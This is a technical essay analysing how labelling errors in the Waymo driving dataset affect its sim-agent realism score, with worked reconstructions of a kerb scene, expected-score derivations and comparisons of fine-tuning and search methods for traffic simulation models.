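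Different roads, newer driving software and smoothing may each explain part of the gap, and the Phoenix samples are small. None of the results gives a rate of false collisions. If smoothing is part of the cause, it probably removes some false collisions along with the jitter, but it would also blunt the sudden change of speed that marks a real crash.

### Telling an error from a real event

If two cars' boxes overlap by a few centimetres for a few steps and both cars continue at a steady speed, the overlap is almost certainly an error. A real crash should change how the cars move. They might lose speed abruptly, change heading or stop where they met.

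Cornelisse argues more broadly that because the dataset represents ordinary driving, its collisions are almost certainly labelling errors. The implied crash rate supports this. The 5,000 scenes contain at most 12.6 hours of traffic. With at least one target per scene, a 4.2% collision rate means at least 210 trajectories with a collision. Even if every crash involved two of them, there would have been at least 105 crashes, or about one every seven minutes. By comparison, Ivanovic and colleagues mention one minor accident in INTERACTION, which has 16.5 hours of recordings.

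Pedestrians' boxes can overlap even when the boxes are correct and nobody has crashed, because people get into cars and walk in close groups. Ivanovic and colleagues say researchers still need a reliable way to distinguish these overlaps from those caused by tracking errors.

Cornelisse's argument is much weaker for road departures, because ordinary driving includes them. Drivers turn into car parks and petrol stations, cut corners and put two wheels on the pavement to park. *TrafficSim* (Suo, Regalado and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Uber's self-driving division on simulated traffic, reports a combined rate of 1.26% for leaving the drivable area and disobeying traffic lights in its own recordings, and attributes it to human behaviour. The paper describes its boxes as very precise and counts a collision only when the overlap exceeds a small threshold, which filters out grazing contact.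 It doesn't show that the 1.26% is free of errors, but we should expect some real violations in any large log.

Pedestrians may also account for part of the 16.3%. According to Ettinger and colleagues, a third of the standard validation scenes have at least one pedestrian among the prediction targets. If the off-road count includes pedestrians, it counts a person walking along the pavement as a road departure.

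The position and length of a road departure help to tell the cases apart. A car that follows a kerb and crosses the line by ten centimetres for half a second probably has an inaccurate bounding box. A car that continues fifteen metres past the line and stops beside other parked cars has probably entered a car park that the map omits. Cases in between are harder, such as a rear wheel that appears to clip the kerb in a tight turn. Drivers do clip kerbs, but a box that is slightly too wide looks the same, so an outsider without camera images often cannot tell which happened.

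### Errors that a model can and cannot predict

Some errors are visible before the simulation begins. If a car stands where the map shows no road, the history given to the model already places it outside the road edge. The model can reproduce the logged road departure by leaving the car there, without driving unsafely. It can also reproduce a logged collision between two parked cars whose boxes overlap from the start by leaving them parked, provided it can handle agents that start in a collision. Wang and colleagues found that their own model sometimes lost control of such agents.

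Parked cars are common in the Waymo data, where Ivanovic and colleagues found that 53.6% of road users are stationary. But Waymo favours moving road users when it selects prediction targets to score, so parked cars should be rarer among those targets.

The model can also partly predict a turn into a car park that is missing from the map if the car is still on its way there. It may have seen many drivers slow down and turn across an unbroken road edge, and it can learn to do this in some of its rollouts. It can also partly predict that cars will pass a wrongly recorded traffic light if others are already passing it during the one second of history. In both cases, the model has to break a rule on the map to match the log, although a real driver there would have broken none.

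Momentary jitter has no such warning signs. If a box jumps twenty centimetres towards a kerb five seconds into the future, nothing in the history or the map indicates when this will happen or to which car. At best, a model can learn that cars close to a kerb appear to cross it a certain share of the time. To reproduce that share, it has to make some of its simulated cars leave the road.

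## How one logged error becomes a penalty for safe driving

The kerb scene that Wang and colleagues found (number dc9b2c377e20b2be in the Waymo data), where the log wrongly shows a car over the road edge, is small enough to work through by hand. Wang and colleagues scored three sets of rollouts for this scene:

| Method | Off-road rate | Off-road likelihood | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation training only | 6.7% | 0.771 | 0.700 |
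| Fine-tuning with GRPO | 0.5% | 0.176 | 0.550 |
| Search | 0.5% | 0.176 | 0.548 |

In the GRPO fine-tuning, a simulated road user gets a reward of −1 for hitting another road user or the road boundary, and 0 otherwise. The method then compares rollouts that start from the same moment:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$. If a quarter of the rollouts clip the kerb, the mean reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The rollouts that clip the kerb then get −1.73 and the others +0.58, so training makes kerb-clipping less probable. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the logged car left the road.

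Search leaves the model unchanged. It generates many more than 32 rollouts, discards those with a collision or a boundary violation, and submits some of the rest. Its off-road likelihood was the same as GRPO's, so the penalty is not a side effect of reinforcement learning.

Off-road likelihood has a weight of 0.25 in the realism score. The loss from this feature is therefore

$$0.25 \times (0.771 - 0.176) = 0.149,$$

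and the whole gap between the imitation model and the GRPO model is 0.150. All the other features together account for about 0.001. In this scene the safer model matched the log about as well as the imitation model in everything except the road departure.

### Reconstructing the two likelihoods

Wang and colleagues do not list the individual rollouts. The following account is a reconstruction from their published scores and the scoring formula, which narrow down what could have happened.

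The number of scored road users can be inferred from the off-road rate. One departure from the road in 32 rollouts would be a rate of 0.6% with five road users, 0.52% with six and 0.45% with seven. Only six fits the reported 0.5%, so that rate means one departure in $6\times 32 = 192$ chances. The imitation model's 6.7% fits 13 departures out of 192, which is 6.77%.

This step assumes that the off-road rate and the likelihood cover the same road users, which is not true of every paper. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), for example, computes its rates over all valid agents but its likelihoods over only the evaluated ones. The likelihood alone gives the same answer, however. Suppose the log shows one car leaving the road, and this car never does so in the safe model's rollouts. With a smoothing constant of 0.001, the value in Emerge Lab's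 code, the logged event has a probability of $0.001/32.002$, or about 0.00003. If the model matches the log perfectly for everyone else, averaging the logarithms and exponentiating the result gives an off-road likelihood of 0.126 for five road users, 0.177 for six and 0.227 for seven. The reported value of 0.176 is closest to the result for six.

The safe model's one departure must belong to a different car, because a departure by the mislabelled car would have raised the likelihood far above 0.176. That leaves four road users who match the log in every rollout:

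$$\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\left[\ln\tfrac{0.001}{32.002}+\ln\tfrac{31.001}{32.002}+4\ln\tfrac{32.001}{32.002}\right]\right)=0.1765.$$

For the imitation model, the best fit has the mislabelled car leaving the road in 8 rollouts and one other car in 5:

$$\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\left[\ln\tfrac{8.001}{32.002}+\ln\tfrac{27.001}{32.002}+4\ln\tfrac{32.001}{32.002}\right]\right)=0.7715.$$

Both results are within 0.001 of the published values. They match exactly if Wang and colleagues cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, which would also explain why 6.77% became 6.7%.

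It is fairly certain that the mislabelled car left the road in 8 of the 13 cases, because 7 would give a likelihood of about 0.75 and 9 would give about 0.79. How the other 5 departures were divided among cars is less certain. Spreading them over several cars gives likelihoods up to 0.773, so the published figure fits a single car only slightly better.

Other versions of the formula fit the published results much worse. With the smoothing constant of 0.1 that Montali and colleagues give for histograms, the safe model would score 0.38. Chen and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues in their appendix, say that Waymo exponentiates before averaging over road users. Under that rule the imitation model would score 0.85 and the safe model 0.83, because one failure among six road users can lower the total by only about a sixth. The published drop to 0.176 is strong evidence that Wang and colleagues'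 evaluation averaged the logarithms, even though a paper from Waymo describes the other rule.

### One departure by the right car

We can use the reconstruction to calculate what other rollouts would have scored in the same scene. All values below use the same six road users and the same formula.

| Road departures in the 32 rollouts | Off-road rate | Off-road likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.1775 |
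| 1 by a correctly logged car | 0.5% | 0.1765 |
| 1 by the mislabelled car | 0.5% | 0.5613 |
| 8 by the mislabelled car, 5 by another | 6.8% | 0.7715 |
| 32 by the mislabelled car | 16.7% | 1.0000 |

The second and third rows have the same off-road rate. If the safe model's single mistake had happened to the mislabelled car instead, its realism score would have risen by $0.25\times(0.5613-0.1765)$, or 0.096, almost two thirds of its gap to the imitation model. Each departure after the first raises the score by less, because the logarithm rises most steeply near zero.

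The full penalty is larger than the published gap, because the safe model would have been ahead on a correct log. If the log had shown the car staying on the road and both sets of rollouts were unchanged, the off-road likelihood would be 0.995 for the safe model and 0.927 for the imitation model. The safe model would then lead by 0.017 in the realism score instead of trailing by 0.149. This calculation leaves out the logged distance to the road edge, which would also change if the box were corrected.

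The two numbers differ so much because the formula gives a small penalty when the logged outcome is fairly likely and a much larger one when it is very unlikely. A car that leaves the road in 8 of 32 rollouts still has a 75% chance of matching a correct log, while a car that never leaves the road has almost no chance of matching the faulty one.

### What the score rewards on average

Any prediction can score badly on a single scene when something improbable happens, so one bad scene does not prove that the score favours unsafe models. Over thousands of scenes, the safe model might still rank first, depending on how probable the errors are and how the score combines the scenes.

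Consider one car whose real driver stays on the road. Let $e$ be the probability, given the model's inputs at the start, that the log will wrongly show the car leaving the road. Let $q$ be the share of rollouts in which the model makes the car leave the road. The inputs don't show whether this particular log will contain an error, so the model has to set $q$ based only on $e$.

Under a pure logarithmic score, such as the negative log-likelihood that Montali and colleagues start from, the expected value is

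$$e\ln q + (1-e)\ln(1-q).$$

Its derivative is zero when $e/q = (1-e)/(1-q)$, so $q=e$. The best-scoring model makes the car leave the road exactly as often as the perception system makes it appear to. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper" and normally count it as a virtue because it rewards a forecaster for stating the true probability, but here the true probability is that of a recording error.

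A plain average of probabilities behaves quite differently. The expected value is then

$$eq+(1-e)(1-q) = (1-e) - (1-2e)\,q,$$

which falls steadily as $q$ rises, provided $e$ is below one half. The best model never leaves the road. It still loses points in the scenes with errors, but no choice of $q$ would do better overall.

Waymo's score, if it works as the kerb scene indicates, lies between the two, because it averages logarithms within a scene but likelihoods across scenes. Suppose a scene has $N$ scored road users and the model matches the log perfectly for all of them except the uncertain car. The expected off-road likelihood is

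$$E(q) = e\,q^{1/N} + (1-e)(1-q)^{1/N}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{e}{1-e}\right)^{N/(N-1)}.$$

With many road users, the exponent approaches 1 and the best $q$ approaches $e$, as under the pure logarithmic score. With only one road user, $E(q)$ reduces to the plain average and the best $q$ is zero. For $e=0.04$, the best $q$ is 0.2% with two road users, 1.4% with four, 2.2% with six and 2.7% with nine. So with more than one road user, the model that scores best still leaves the road sometimes, though less often than the log shows.

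Entrants submit 32 rollouts, so they cannot match 2.2% exactly. The table gives the expected scores for $e=0.04$, including the smoothing constant of 0.001. The last column assumes six road users.

| Rollouts in which the car leaves the road | Pure logarithmic score | Plain average | Waymo's score for this feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 32 | −0.415 | 0.960 | 0.967 |
| 1 of 32 | −0.169 | 0.931 | 0.977 |
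| 2 of 32 | −0.173 | 0.902 | 0.975 |
| 4 of 32 | −0.211 | 0.845 | 0.967 |
| 8 of 32 | −0.332 | 0.730 | 0.947 |

Going from 8 bad rollouts to 1 raises Waymo's score, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' observation that collision likelihood usually rises as the collision rate falls. Going from 1 to 0 lowers the score to about its value at 4 bad rollouts. A model designed only to maximise the score would therefore send this car off the road in one rollout.

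One bad rollout raises the expected off-road likelihood by 0.010 and, after weighting, the realism score by 0.0026. The gain is larger if the log may be wrong about more than one road user in the scene. When their errors are independent, the expected likelihood for the scene is the product of the expected likelihoods for each road user, so the best $q$ for each is the same as before. If all six road users each have a 4% chance of a false road departure, one bad rollout for each raises the expected off-road likelihood from 0.818 to 0.872, which adds 0.013 to the realism score.

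These figures assume that the model can control exactly how many of its 32 rollouts leave the road. A real model usually samples each rollout at random, and with $q=2.2\%$ it would leave the road in none of them about half the time. Because a count of zero lowers the score so much when the log contains an error, the best rate for independent random rollouts is higher, about 4.5%, with an expected score of 0.973. With such a small sample, the model therefore scores best by leaving the road at a rate slightly above the error rate.

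The value of 4% is an assumption, close to the share of recorded trajectories in which Cornelisse found a collision. But $e$ is the chance for a particular car in a particular scene, and it will be much lower for a car in the middle of a wide lane than for one beside a kerb. For road departures, where Cornelisse's share was 16.3%, the formula gives a best $q$ of about 12% if the model cannot tell which cars are more likely to have a departure in the log. A better model could tell this for some cars, and would produce its departures where the log is most likely to show one.

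The same formula gives the value of $e$ above which a careless model beats a safe one on average. Suppose the careless model leaves the road in 8 of 32 rollouts, like the imitation model with the mislabelled car, and the safe model never does. If there are six road users and the other five match the log perfectly, the careless model has the better average once $e$ exceeds about 7%. Below that, the safe model does, despite its heavy losses in the scenes with errors. For a car passing very close to a kerb, a 7% chance that at least one of 80 boxes crosses the line seems plausible, though nobody has measured it.

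### Real crashes and false ones

So far we have assumed that every logged event is false. If the real driver also leaves the road with probability $r$, the log records every such departure, and real and false events are mutually exclusive, then the pure logarithmic score is highest at $q = r+e$. The score cannot separate $r$ from $e$ because the log records real and false events in the same way.

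The $r$ is there because a score for simulators used to test planners has to penalise models that never produce collisions. Montali and colleagues warn that removing all collisions from a simulator would leave out rare events that happen in real driving. Some drivers are distracted, and a poor planner should end up in some collisions with simulated traffic. If every other driver were perfectly careful, the test would be easier than real driving.

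But the Waymo data are poorly suited to setting the right rate. Montali and colleagues write that the dataset has few examples of rare driving events and suggest adding more collisions and close calls. If real crashes are that rare in the log, nearly all of its apparent collisions come from errors, and a model that learns to match their frequency is not learning how distracted people drive. The model would also collide in the wrong situations, because perception errors are common among tightly packed cars that are slow or stationary, while distracted drivers are dangerous at high speed.

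Road departures are harder to judge, and some of the 12% in the example above would be realistic behaviour. For instance, drivers sometimes turn into car parks that aren't on the map, so a model that never does this stays within the mapped road but imitates drivers less accurately.

Wang and colleagues call the evaluation inherently unfair to safer methods. It is a fair test of which model best predicts the log, because the log contained a road departure and the safe model gave it almost no probability. It becomes unfair when developers use the result to measure how realistically the cars drive. Waymo defines realism as a match with real driving, and the real car had not left the road.

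### What a yes or no leaves out

Because Waymo records a road departure as a single yes or no, one false step in the log counts as much as 80. If Waymo instead pooled this feature over time, as it does with speed, a car with one false step would also have 79 steps that the safe model predicts almost perfectly. With the same smoothing constant and six road users, the off-road likelihood for the scene would be about 0.97, compared with 0.18 under the yes/no treatment. The false step is equally improbable under the model in both cases, but pooling makes it an eightieth of the car's record instead of the whole record.

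The same treatment applies to the rollouts. In Cornelisse's experiment with artificial collisions, one collision in each of the 32 rollouts cut the realism score from 0.82 to 0.57. Cornelisse changed only the collision flags, not the cars' paths, so all other features, including speed and distance, kept their values. The code flags all road users at once, so the result doesn't depend on how the score averages over them.

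Each additional rollout with a collision lowers the score by about $0.25/32$, or 0.008. A random policy scores 0.454 in the same scenes, so one step of contact in every rollout removes more than two thirds of the copied log's lead over random driving.

Once a rollout contains a collision, further collisions in it do not lower the score. The score therefore drops much less when two cars overlap for all eight seconds of one rollout than when they touch for a tenth of a second in each of the 32. This is defensible if the aim is to estimate how often a simulated drive goes wrong, since one rollout went wrong in the first case and all of them did in the second. But the score does not distinguish a scrape from a head-on crash, and a developer would want to know which the simulator produces.

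A false collision in the log favours bad driving for the same reason. Cornelisse points out that a single mislabelled collision lets a policy that collides at every step score higher than one that never collides. The other features reduce this advantage, because a car that stays in contact with another will also have the wrong distance to the nearest object and probably the wrong time to collision. But those two features together have a weight of about 0.20, against 0.25 for the collision itself. A model can also avoid most of the penalty on those features by making only brief contact, which earns full credit for the collision and leaves the distances almost unchanged.

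*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) prefers the Waymo score to the metrics of nuPlan, a benchmark for driving software, because nuPlan's metrics mostly check thresholds and constraints, while the Waymo score measures how human-like a distribution is. That contrast holds for speeds and distances, but half of the Waymo score's weight also comes from threshold checks, for collisions and road departures. The right answer is fixed in nuPlan's checks but comes from the log in Waymo's.

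Timing doesn't affect the match either. If the log falsely shows a car leaving the road in the fifth second, a simulated car that really leaves the road still matches it, even if it does so in the first second, on the other side of the road, or ends up ten metres beyond the kerb. Only the distance to the road edge, which has a weight of 0.05, would reflect how far the car strayed, and it doesn't depend on when the car did so.

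This affects how favourably to judge the imitation model in the kerb scene. Its eight road departures could mean that it had learned to predict errors from cars so close to a kerb, or just that it drove poorly, and the score would be the same either way. Poor driving would also explain why, in the reconstruction, the model sent another car off the road in five rollouts, although that car stayed on the road in the log.

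## How much the errors change the measured ranking of models

In the kerb scene, one error in the log lowered the safer model's realism score by 0.15. But models are ranked by their average score over nearly 45,000 test scenes, and a safer model usually scores higher where the log is correct. The errors change the ranking only if they lower the safer model's total score by more than it gains in the correctly logged scenes.

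### A copy of the log without collisions

Cornelisse estimated the total penalty with a policy that drives exactly as the log shows but never collides or leaves the road. In each of 5,000 random training scenes, Cornelisse copied the log 32 times and set every collision and off-road flag in the copies to "no", leaving the log's own flags unchanged. The copies scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard at the time. That was probably late 2025 or early 2026, because the essay's suggested citation gives the year as 2025 but its text says that three years have passed since the challenge opened in 2023.

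In Emerge Lab's version of the score, which Cornelisse used, unedited copies of the log score 0.82 to 0.83, so clearing the flags lowered the score by about 0.1. If each logged collision (4.2% of trajectories) and road departure (16.3%) had reduced the score only by its own share of the average, the drop would have been $0.25\times(0.042+0.163)$, or 0.05. The actual drop was about twice that, which makes sense if one mismatched road user lowers the likelihood of a whole scene.

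Cornelisse cleared every apparent event, including real ones, so the result doesn't mean that logged errors lower a safe model's score by 0.1. Road departures account for four fifths of the 0.05, and many of those are probably real turns into unmapped car parks, which a realistic model should sometimes reproduce.

Cornelisse also edited only the flags, leaving the paths unchanged. This is a good approximation for a false event caused by an inaccurate box, because moving the car a few centimetres would remove the event and hardly affect the other features. But a car whose path ends in an unmapped car park can stay on the mapped road only by driving somewhere else. It would then also match the log less well on speed and distance, so the test understates the loss for these cars.

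All 32 edited copies also keep every car on the road, which brings the largest penalty when the log shows a car leaving it. Most trained models vary enough to reproduce the logged departure occasionally, and even one match recovers much of the lost score.

The rank is approximate, because Cornelisse compared training scenes with a leaderboard based on hidden test scenes. Cornelisse's score also used nine features, while the current leaderboard uses ten. Wang and colleagues expect the 2025 scoring to add 0.014 to scores from 2024. With that adjustment, the edited copies would still score only about 0.73, and just one of the 14 entries listed in *RLFTSim* scores lower.

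A model can also score this low by driving badly. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes a model with adjustable driving behaviour that scored 0.7145 on the 2025 test server. Its gap to the leaders, like that of the edited copies, lies mainly in collisions and road departures, but the paper attributes the gap to the model's own errors building up over the eight seconds. The overall score does not show whether a model has too many collisions or none.

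### How closely the leading models match logged events

*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* reports a collision likelihood of 0.971 and an off-road likelihood of 0.955 for its model, SMART-R1. Each has a weight of 0.25, so the model loses 0.018 on the two together, compared with about 0.1 for Cornelisse's edited copies.

SMART-R1 could not average an off-road likelihood of 0.955 if its simulated cars always stayed on the road. If Waymo averages the logarithms, as the evidence suggests, a scene scores at most 0.32 when a road user leaves the road in the log but in none of the 32 rollouts. That limit assumes nine scored road users, the maximum. An overall average of 0.955 therefore allows such misses in at most 6.5% of scenes. If Waymo instead exponentiates before averaging, the misses can affect at most about 4.5% of road users. Jiang and colleagues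 found that 11.1% of road users leave the road in the log, so SMART-R1 must reproduce many of these departures in at least some of its rollouts.

Many of these departures are predictable, so a model trained by ordinary imitation learns to reproduce them, and a safer version of the same model may well keep most of them. Cornelisse's policy reproduces none, so its result shows how heavily the score depends on matching the logs on these events, but it is a poor guide to how many places in the ranking a real safety-trained model would lose.

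### Four ways of fine-tuning one model

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one imitation model in four ways and measured safety and realism. One of these, supervised fine-tuning, continues the imitation training on scenes where the model had collided. The other three use reinforcement learning with the same penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Unlike REINFORCE, advantage actor-critic (A2C) trains a second network to predict the expected reward, which makes the training signal less noisy.

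| Method | Realism score | Collision rate | Off-road rate | Average distance from log | Distance of closest rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation training only | 0.724 | 12.4% | 15.3% | 2.82 m | 1.32 m |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.726 | 12.3% | 15.2% | 2.84 m | 1.33 m |
| REINFORCE | 0.694 | 8.7% | 11.3% | 2.85 m | 2.12 m |
| A2C | 0.703 | 7.5% | 10.7% | 2.77 m | 2.01 m |
| GRPO | 0.728 | 9.3% | 12.0% | 2.59 m | 1.46 m |

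The realism score does not always fall when the model becomes safer. REINFORCE and A2C made the model safer and lowered its score, but GRPO cut collisions by a quarter and road departures by a fifth, and the score rose slightly.

The most useful comparison is between REINFORCE and GRPO. Their collision rates differ by only 0.6 percentage points and their off-road rates by 0.7, but their realism scores differ by 0.034. If disagreement with logged errors had caused most of the drop in REINFORCE's realism score, GRPO's score should have dropped nearly as much.

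The last two columns suggest a better explanation, which is that the rollouts bunched together after REINFORCE and none covered what the real driver did. The average rollout was about as far from the log as before, but the closest rollout was 60% further away. Wang and colleagues also plotted where one car ended up in 256 rollouts. The imitation model's endpoints were widely spread, while those of REINFORCE and A2C were clustered in a small area.

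GRPO kept more of the variety, probably because it penalizes moving away from the imitation model and because Wang and colleagues added a reward for varied choices. They didn't test the penalty and the reward separately, so it isn't clear from their results how much each one helped.

### Discarding unsafe rollouts

Search is a cleaner test because it only filters the rollouts of an unchanged model. Wang and colleagues chose the final 32 rollouts from up to 1,024 per scene. They also tried clustering, which groups rollouts by where the road users end up and picks one from each group, so that the final 32 are more varied.

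| Selection | Realism score | Motion | Interaction | Map | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.724 | 0.468 | 0.745 | 0.840 | 12.4% | 15.3% |
| Clustering | 0.732 | 0.466 | 0.764 | 0.844 | 11.1% | 15.9% |
| Search | 0.758 | 0.466 | 0.803 | 0.864 | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Search and clustering | 0.759 | 0.467 | 0.806 | 0.864 | 11.8% | 5.4% |

Over the whole sample, search cut the off-road rate by two thirds and raised the realism score by 0.034, although it lowered the score by 0.152 in the kerb scene. The gains from removing needless road departures were much larger than the losses in scenes like that one, so the score does not generally fall when driving becomes safer.

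The gain is hard to explain. Under Waymo's group weights, the map features contributed only 0.008 of it and the interaction features 0.026, yet the collision rate fell by less than one percentage point. Also, 11.5% of road users still collided after a filter that should have removed every rollout with a collision, probably because the filter and the published rate don't count the same collisions. The off-road result is easier to interpret because the off-road rate and the map score both moved as expected.

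Search also increased the average time to produce 32 rollouts for one scene from 0.69 to 7.62 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Wang and colleagues combined GRPO, search and clustering in their leaderboard entry, which scored 0.778.

### Lost variety or logged errors?

A model can score low after safety training because its rollouts have become less varied or because they do not match errors in the log. Lost variety lowers the speed and acceleration scores even in scenes without collisions, and the closest rollout is then hardly closer to the log than the average one. A mismatch with logged errors mainly lowers the collision and off-road likelihoods, and only in scenes where the log contains a collision or off-road event.

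The best test would be to score each model separately on scenes with and without logged events. Evaluations on cleaned data partly do this. The kerb scene is a single example of such a test, and almost all of the penalty there comes from disagreement with the log.

Other results suggest a loss of variety. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* steers an existing model while it runs by lowering the probability of moves that a second network rates as unreasonable. The collision rate fell from 4.7% to 3.9% and the off-road rate from 12.5% to 11.6%, but the realism score also fell, from 0.765 to 0.719. The paper attributes the lower score to the metric favouring the log, which can show a driver braking for something the recording car could not see.

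Its own figures suggest something else. The average rollout moved closer to the log, from 3.88 to 3.55 metres, while the distance of the closest rollout grew from 1.99 to 3.34 metres. The best of the 32 was then barely better than the average, so the rollouts must have been nearly identical. The motion score fell from 0.459 to 0.342, which false collisions in the log could hardly cause. (The three published group scores imply an overall score of 0.705 under Waymo's weights, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.)

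Safety-trained agents can also score lower because they move unlike people. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports a realism score of 0.68 for agents that learned to drive among copies of themselves. A model with imitation training scored 0.755 despite a worse collision rate. The self-play agents were weakest on speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object. The motion features probably account for more than half of the gap, which suggests that the lower score is not mainly a penalty for safety. Adding a little human data to the training raised the score to 0.725, with gains on every feature.

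Reinforcement learning can lower the realism score even when it is meant to raise it. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* compared four such methods, starting from a model that scored 0.7734 on 2% of the validation scenes. Three of them lowered the score: GRPO to 0.7701, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to 0.7682 and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) to 0.7611. Favouring safety over the log cannot explain these drops, so a fall in realism after reinforcement learning is weak evidence about logged errors unless the researchers also report variety and results for each feature.

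### Rewarding safety directly

Ahmadi and colleagues provide the best evidence that logged events lower the average score of a safer model. They fine-tuned the same imitation model with different rewards and measured the results on 8,800 validation scenes:

| Reward | Realism score | Collision rate | Off-road rate | Distance of closest rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation model) | 0.7769 | 5.67% | 15.14% | 1.30 m |
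| Realism score | 0.7818 | 4.53% | 14.71% | 1.31 m |
| Collisions, road departures and distance from log | 0.7788 | 4.93% | 14.73% | 1.32 m |
| Collisions and road departures | 0.7769 | 4.51% | 13.95% | 1.36 m |

The reward for avoiding collisions and road departures produced the safest model but did not improve realism. On the full validation set of 44,097 scenes, the safest model scored 0.7786 for realism and the imitation model scored 0.7804. *RLFTSim* compared the two models scene by scene and found the difference statistically significant.

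Nearly all of this loss came from the map features. Their score fell from 0.9167 to 0.9117 even though the cars left the road less often, and this drop accounts for 0.00175 of the total loss of 0.0018. The motion score fell by 0.0013 and the interaction score rose slightly. The closest rollout was a little further from the log, so the model lost some variety, but far less than with REINFORCE in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The most likely explanation for the lower map score is that the safer model stopped reproducing some of the road departures in the log.

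This explanation is uncertain because the map group also includes traffic lights and distance to the road edge, and Ahmadi and colleagues don't report separate results for these. They also don't show which of the eliminated road departures were errors and which were real turns into car parks. If the explanation is right, cutting the off-road rate by 8% lowered this model's score by about 0.002.

Search had the opposite effect in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where a much larger cut in the off-road rate raised the map score. Their imitation model was weaker, at 0.724 under the older scoring, and probably made more mistakes unrelated to the log. Removing those mistakes improves both safety and realism. A better model makes fewer of them, so further cuts in the off-road rate increasingly remove departures from the road that the log also contains.

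### Training on the realism score

Both SMART-R1 and the model in *RLFTSim* use the realism score as their reward, so any logged error enters the training signal directly. In *RLFTSim*, the reward for one rollout depends on how much the score would change without it:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} M_{-j} - M_{-i},$$

where $M_{-i}$ is the realism score of the group without rollout $i$, and $N$ is the number of rollouts. The reward is positive if leaving out this rollout hurts the score more than leaving out an average one. *RLFTSim* trains with four rollouts per scene.

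We can work out what this reward does in a scene like the one with the kerb. Suppose there are six scored road users, one car leaves the road in one of the four rollouts, and everything else matches the log. The formula and smoothing constant that fit the kerb scene give these rewards from the off-road feature:

| What the log shows for this car | Reward for the rollout with the departure | Reward for each of the other three |
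|---|---|---|
| It stays on the road | −0.012 | +0.004 |
| It leaves the road | +0.107 | −0.036 |

The reward for matching a logged departure is almost nine times the penalty for producing one that is not in the log. Training therefore makes a departure more probable if the log contains one in more than about 10% of similar cases, and less probable otherwise. This should remove most responses to random jitter, which rarely affects any particular car, and strengthen departures that the model can predict, whether they come from a car park missing from the map or a repeated mapping error.

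The measured rates are consistent with this but don't prove it. Training on the realism score cut the collision rate by 20%, as much as training on the safety reward did, but it cut the off-road rate by only 3%, compared with 8% for the safety reward. Logged road departures are more common than logged collisions and often easier to predict, so the realism score rewards a model more for reproducing them.

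The two models with almost equal collision rates, 4.53% and 4.51%, also differ in their interaction scores. On the full validation set, the model trained on the realism score reached 0.8070 and the model trained for safety reached 0.8037. The first model may match the logged distances between cars more closely, or its remaining collisions may more often involve the cars that collide in the log. The published results are not detailed enough to distinguish between these explanations.

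SMART-R1 uses a simpler rule. It subtracts 0.77, roughly the starting model's average, from the realism score of a scene's rollouts. Training makes the behaviour more probable if the result is positive and less probable if it is negative. In the kerb scene, the imitation model's rollouts would get $0.700-0.77=-0.07$ and the safer model's would get $0.550-0.77=-0.22$. Training would therefore discourage both, but it would discourage the safer model's driving about three times as strongly.

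SMART-R1 improved on its supervised predecessor by 0.0012 on the test set. The features contributed as follows:

| Feature | Before | After | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-road likelihood | 0.9524 | 0.9554 | 0.00075 |
| Four motion features (average) | 0.4931 | 0.4944 | 0.00025 |
| Collision likelihood | 0.9702 | 0.9709 | 0.00018 |
| Traffic light violation | 0.9805 | 0.9817 | 0.00006 |
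| Other features | | | −0.00001 |

About three fifths of the gain came from off-road likelihood. The paper presents this as an improvement in safety, but it reports no collision or off-road rates, and a higher likelihood can also come from reproducing more logged departures. In a scene like the one with the kerb, a single matching departure adds about 0.38 to the off-road likelihood. Gains of that size in fewer than 1% of scenes could produce the whole rise of 0.003.

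Neither paper checks whether the model learned to reproduce errors. *RLFTSim* shows examples in which fine-tuning prevents a collision or road departure that is absent from the log. These are real improvements, but they don't test whether the model copies errors in the log. A direct check would compare off-road rates before and after training, separately for cars that leave the road in the log and cars that don't. If the rate rose for the first group and fell for the second, researchers could inspect the first group for faulty boxes and maps. *RLFTSim* acknowledges that scores may be levelling off partly because of flaws in the score itself.

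### Gaps between the leading entries

Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026), in *AutoWorld*, give the most recent comparison of leading models under the 2025 scoring:

| Model | Training, as the paper groups it | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| AutoWorld | Imitation | 0.7865 |
| DecompGAIL | Reinforcement learning | 0.7864 |
| SMART-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 0.7858 |
| RLFTSim | Reinforcement learning | 0.7857 |
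| TrajTok | Imitation | 0.7852 |
| CAT-K | Imitation | 0.7846 |
| SMART | Imitation | 0.7814 |
| Wang and colleagues' model | Reinforcement learning | 0.7779 |

*RLFTSim* reports a score of 0.7867 for its own model, which would rank the model first. But to compare models from different years, the paper assumes a perfect traffic-light score for every entry, which adds about 0.001. TrajTok and CAT-K rise by the same amount in its table. Without this adjustment, RLFTSim scores 0.7857, the same figure that *AutoWorld* lists.

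The first two entries differ by 0.0001, and the first six are within 0.0019 of each other. *RLFTSim* puts the standard error of a model's average score at about 0.0003 on the full validation set, which is nearly as large as the test set. Comparing two models scene by scene can detect smaller differences, because both are scored on the same easy and difficult scenes, but without such a comparison a gap of 0.0001 is weak evidence that one model is better.

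AutoWorld leads without any reward-based training. It uses laser-scanner data to predict how the scene will develop, and its sampling method makes rollouts more varied while giving less weight to those with collisions or road departures. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues found that turning this sampling off lowered the realism score from 0.7746 to 0.7597 on a set of interactive validation scenes.

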